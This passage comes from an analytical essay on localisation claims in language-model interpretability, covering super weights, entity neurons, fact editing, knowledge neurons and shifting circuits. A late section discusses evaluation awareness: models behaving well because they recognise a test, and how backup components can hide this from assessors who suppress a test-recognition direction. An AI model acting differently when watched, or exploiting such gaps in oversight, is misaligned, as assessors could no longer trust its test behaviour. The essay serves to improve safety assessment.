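| Intact | 70.1% | 73.5% | 5.7 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 0.5% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 69.9% | 6.1 |
| Super weight removed, its main effect restored | 50.1% | 12.8% | 721 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

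The super weight is in the third layer's MLP, in the matrix that turns the activations of the MLP's units into a vector for the residual stream. It multiplies one unit's unusually large activation to produce a huge entry in that vector, which stays in the residual stream at the same size and token position through all later layers. Removing the weight shrinks this entry by 75%. Common words and punctuation then dominate the output. The probability of "the" roughly doubles, and that of a comma rises tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, whereas the damaged model's most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%.

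When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the huge entry, average accuracy regained a little over two fifths of what it had lost. Two of the seven tests returned to their intact scores to the second decimal, which is odd enough to deserve a check, but perplexity stayed above 700. The weight must therefore also act through other tokens.

Few lesions satisfy the first premise of the localisation argument so well, and the control rules out the possibility that lesioning any large weight would have the same effect. It is still hard to call this weight the seat of a particular behaviour, because almost everything the model does depends on it. The huge entry is also the same whatever the prompt, so it cannot carry information about what to say next. In the terms used for Nif, it looks permissive rather than instructive. Mean ablation of the entry would test this. Because the entry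 hardly varies, replacing it with its average should do almost no harm, even though shrinking it towards zero is disastrous.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the lesion in five models at the positions Yu and colleagues had published. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.6 to about 42,000, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model that can no longer write may still rank four given answers fairly well, so the same lesion can look fatal or moderate depending on the measure.

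They also tested five other models, found no effect and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. This conclusion is premature because they selected weights in those models by size. Yu and colleagues had located super weights by looking for spikes in activation, and had already shown that most of the largest weights hardly matter. The five models may have super weights that a search by size misses.

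Models can also depend heavily on a few larger parts, such as neurons or whole MLPs. Qin and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, masked neurons one by one, starting with those ranked most important, and found that masking 3 to 10 was enough to destroy a model's language ability. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* examines models in which each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made it produce repetitive, uninformative text. Redundancy is therefore not a general property of language models, since they can tolerate the loss of three name-copying heads and still collapse when one weight is removed.

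### Neurons for particular people and places

A component is a better candidate for the seat of a behaviour if its loss damages that behaviour and spares similar ones. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, they wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and ranked the model's MLP neurons by how strongly and consistently each responded to the name. For 99% of the entities, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

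They then multiplied the top neuron's activation by a factor lowered in steps from 1 to −3. When the factor for the Barack Obama neuron was −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale whose baseline is the model's answers about unfamiliar names. Recall of facts about Trump fell only to 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, the top neuron passed the researchers' tests for a specific effect.

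In the reverse experiment, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave the X an average entity's activations and then activated the single neuron for the named entity. Of the 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, 63.3% now had the right answer among the model's five most likely next tokens, compared with 1.8% when the researchers activated another entity's neuron or none.

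This goes well beyond an ordinary lesion, but both interventions were strong. A multiplier of −3 reverses the neuron's output and triples its strength, rather than just removing it. In the reverse experiment, the researchers chose the best strength for each entity from a range of up to 200 times the neuron's normal departure from the average. They acknowledge that this choice makes the results optimistic.

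It is also unclear what the neurons respond to. One neuron ranked first across misspellings of Obama's name, and another ranked first for "Paris" in several languages, which suggests that they respond to the entity rather than the spelling. But the published list gives the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Troy and Helen of Troy. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each name, so these neurons may respond partly to a shared final word. The causal effects were weaker and less consistent in the six other models they tested.

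Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as points of access to facts that the model may store elsewhere. On that reading, the Obama neuron is at most the seat of recognising Obama, not the place where the model stores the name of his wife.

### Where facts are found and where edits work

If a component is the seat of a fact, it should be a good place to change the fact. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to find where GPT-style models hold facts. The experimenter adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as the name of a building, so that the model no longer gives the right city. The experimenter then restores the normal activations at one place and measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

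tracing effect = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) / (intact probability − probability with noise)

In one example, the intact model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and the noise lowers it to 0.001. If restoring a layer raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect there would be one half. The largest average effects occurred in the MLPs of early and middle layers, so Meng and colleagues designed an editing method, ROME, that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one of these MLPs.

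Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing a fact to a layer hardly predicted how well editing that layer would work. They tested 652 facts known to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. At layer 6, the usual target of the editing method ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

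Part of the reason may be that ROME achieved, on average, over 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

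Tracing shows where the network carries a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change can override it. Because an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute, a successful edit does not show where the original fact was stored. For example, if an experimenter can install a new fact at almost any layer, installing it at layer 6 does not show that the old one was there.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) made the same point with a stricter control. Earlier work had picked 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B because a simple classifier could use their outputs to tell true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads' outputs made the model more truthful. In each of 16 repetitions, the same procedure had much less effect at 16 random heads. By ordinary standards, this would be well-controlled and convincing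 evidence for localisation.

But the vectors came from the same activations used to choose the heads, which favoured the chosen heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best possible edit for each set. Editing the random heads then worked about as well as editing the chosen ones, and both worked about as well as editing all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were as effective on their own, though the classifier had done poorly on all five. The originally chosen heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. A fair control must therefore fit edits at other locations equally well.

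Work on super weights also shows that a method for finding sensitive parts of a model can pick a very poor place to make changes. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, on the science test, and accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, which is chance. Training 4,096 random weights in the same matrices raised it to 64%. Yu and colleagues had found only two super weights in that model, so most of the weights in the trained sets were merely large, and the failure is not specific to super weights.

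### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that a model stores each fact in a few MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. They found these neurons with a gradient method that estimates how much each neuron's activation affects the probability of the answer. They then checked that suppressing or amplifying the neurons changed that probability.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar. They found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", in the same range of layers as the neurons for facts. Suppressing the first made singular words less likely and plural ones more likely. It also affected words such as "scattered", which have no number but tend to occur with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to track which words occur together rather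 than grammatical number.

Editing the neurons had large effects on probability but rarely changed the model's choice. On four tests of agreement between words such as "this" and their nouns, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points, from at least 97%. Niu and colleagues count this against the thesis. By itself, though, the result repeats the argument against localisation, and other parts of the network may have compensated for the edited neurons.

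Their examples of edited facts are harder to explain with backup components. After ROME had changed the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". When they edited it to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Backups could explain why the edit worked for one wording and failed for another only if different wordings use different components, in which case the edited site was not the seat of the whole fact.

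Later work has moved further from the idea that each fact has a fixed location. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports "degenerate" knowledge neurons, different neurons that can store the same fact. Lesioning them one at a time would then fail to reveal any of them, as with the toy duplicates. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) argues that the original thesis is too rigid about storage and neglects attention's role in expressing a fact.

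*Darkness Visible* (2026) makes the most direct challenge, repeating the gradient method on 20 factual prompts in one layer of 3,072 neurons. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, whereas a method that found stored facts should have picked out different neurons for prompts about Paris and Jupiter. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the right answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average. The paper concludes that these neurons influence the answer by pushing the output towards common function words, rather than by storing the answer.

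A neuron can have a large gradient whether it raises or lowers the right answer's score, so a gradient method could easily mistake a neuron that suppresses a fact for one that stores it. The test covered only 20 prompts and one layer, and it ablated neurons only by setting them to zero, which is too little to settle where facts are stored. But a rise in the right answer's probability after ablation contradicts the prediction that removing neurons that store a fact makes it harder to recall.

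### Circuits that move during training

Further training can make a true localisation claim false. Engineers often locate the parts of a model responsible for a task and train only those, freezing the rest to try to preserve other abilities. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested the assumption behind this practice by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B without freezing anything and locating the task's circuit again at intervals.

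The distance a circuit moved is the sum of the absolute changes in the effects of all connections. If one connection's effect fell from 0.8 to 0.1 while another's rose from 0.1 to 0.8, the distance would be 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Circuits moved a good deal during training, even for a task on which the model started with over 85% accuracy. The effects of connections involving attention changed much more than those of connections involving MLPs. Freezing everything outside the original circuit would have frozen parts that the model would otherwise have started to use.

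Some of the measured movement may be noise. When circuits were found from two random samples of the same data, their attention parts agreed less well than their MLP parts. A circuit that varies from sample to sample will appear to move even if the network stays the same. Subtracting the distance between circuits found from two samples at the same point in training would show how much of the movement is real.

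Some locations are much more durable. Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same positions before and after instruction training, and Yona and colleagues found nearly the same map of entity neurons. Both are in MLPs, which fits the pattern *Navigating by Old Maps* describes. The paper suggests that locating parts before training has seemed to work because engineers have mostly used it on tasks that depend on factual knowledge and therefore on MLPs. Relying on a circuit found before the latest round of training would be unwise for skills that depend on attention.

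### Suppressing a representation in a safety test

The same inferences matter in safety assessments. A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Assessors can look for a direction in activation space that is more active on tests than on ordinary prompts, suppress it and see whether the model still behaves well. Anthropic has reported such experiments in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new Claude models.

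If suppressing a model's recognition of a test makes bad behaviour more common, the good behaviour may have depended on that recognition, or the suppression may have damaged whatever keeps the model from behaving badly. To distinguish these explanations, assessors need to suppress random directions, and meaningful directions unrelated to tests, by the same amount, and check that the model can still do ordinary tasks. Given the result with random heads in Alpaca-7B, they should also tune the interventions they compare with equal care.

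If the behaviour stays the same after assessors suppress a direction that represents "this is a test", they may conclude that the model would behave equally well outside a test. This is the riskier inference because it uses the same reasoning as the argument against localisation, which can fail when another component compensates. Suppose the direction contributes 3 units to the model's "this is a test" signal, and the model behaves well whenever the signal exceeds 1.5. If a backup contributes nothing in the intact model but 2 units when the direction is suppressed, the signal falls only to 2 and the behaviour does not change. The model still behaves well because it recognises the test, but assessors would have to suppress both sources to discover this.

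Partial suppression can have the same result without any backup, because the suppressed direction may carry only part of the signal, as the core neurons for true and false statements do. A second direction that always carries the same information could also keep the signal above the threshold.

The assessors should therefore test whether the model still recognises tests while the direction is suppressed. They could train a separate classifier on the activations of later layers and see whether it can still distinguish tests from ordinary prompts under suppression. The model's written output is weaker evidence, because the model may stop mentioning the test and still act on the information. If the classifier still succeeds, unchanged behaviour reveals little about how the model would act without recognising the test. If it fails, unchanged behaviour is stronger evidence that the model would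 act the same way, although a classifier can miss information that the model uses.

Compensation also has more time to occur in safety tests than in most lesion experiments. A test in which the model takes many steps can run to thousands of tokens, and the clues that it is a test stay in the text, so the model has many chances to recognise them.

### The form of a defensible claim

A claim based on a lesion should specify the model and its stage of training, the inputs, what replaced the component's output, which other components were intact and able to respond, and the size of the effect on a named measure. It should also report the effect of the same intervention on a suitable control. The previous examples show why these details matter. The entity neurons had weaker effects in other models, the edit to Canada's capital worked for only one wording, and the loss of a super weight looked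 far worse when measured by perplexity than by multiple-choice tests.

The claim by Yona and colleagues that suppressing a neuron selectively erases recall of one entity is a good one to rewrite, because their experiments supply most of the details:

| Item | Claim for the Obama neuron |
|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B, before instruction training |
| Component | Neuron 10941 in layer 2 |
| Inputs | Short factual prompts about Barack Obama, in English |
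| Intervention | Multiply the neuron's activation by −3 at every token |
| Other components | All intact and free to respond |
| Effect | Recall score falls from 1.0 to 0.123 |
| Control | Under the same intervention, recall of facts about Donald Trump falls from 1.0 to 0.996 |

Reversing and tripling this neuron's output makes Qwen2.5-7B lose most of its ability to recall facts about Obama on these prompts, but hardly affects its recall of facts about Trump. This does not show that the neuron stores the facts, or what would happen if it were set to zero or to its average, which would be gentler and would leave more room for compensation.

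Of the 200 neurons tested, one for each entity, 131 had a specific effect by the researchers' criteria. The other 69 results do not rule out neurons for those entities, because another neuron may have supplied the same information. A reasonable next test would be to suppress the five highest-ranked neurons together for each of those 69 entities and compare the loss with that from suppressing five neurons belonging to other entities.
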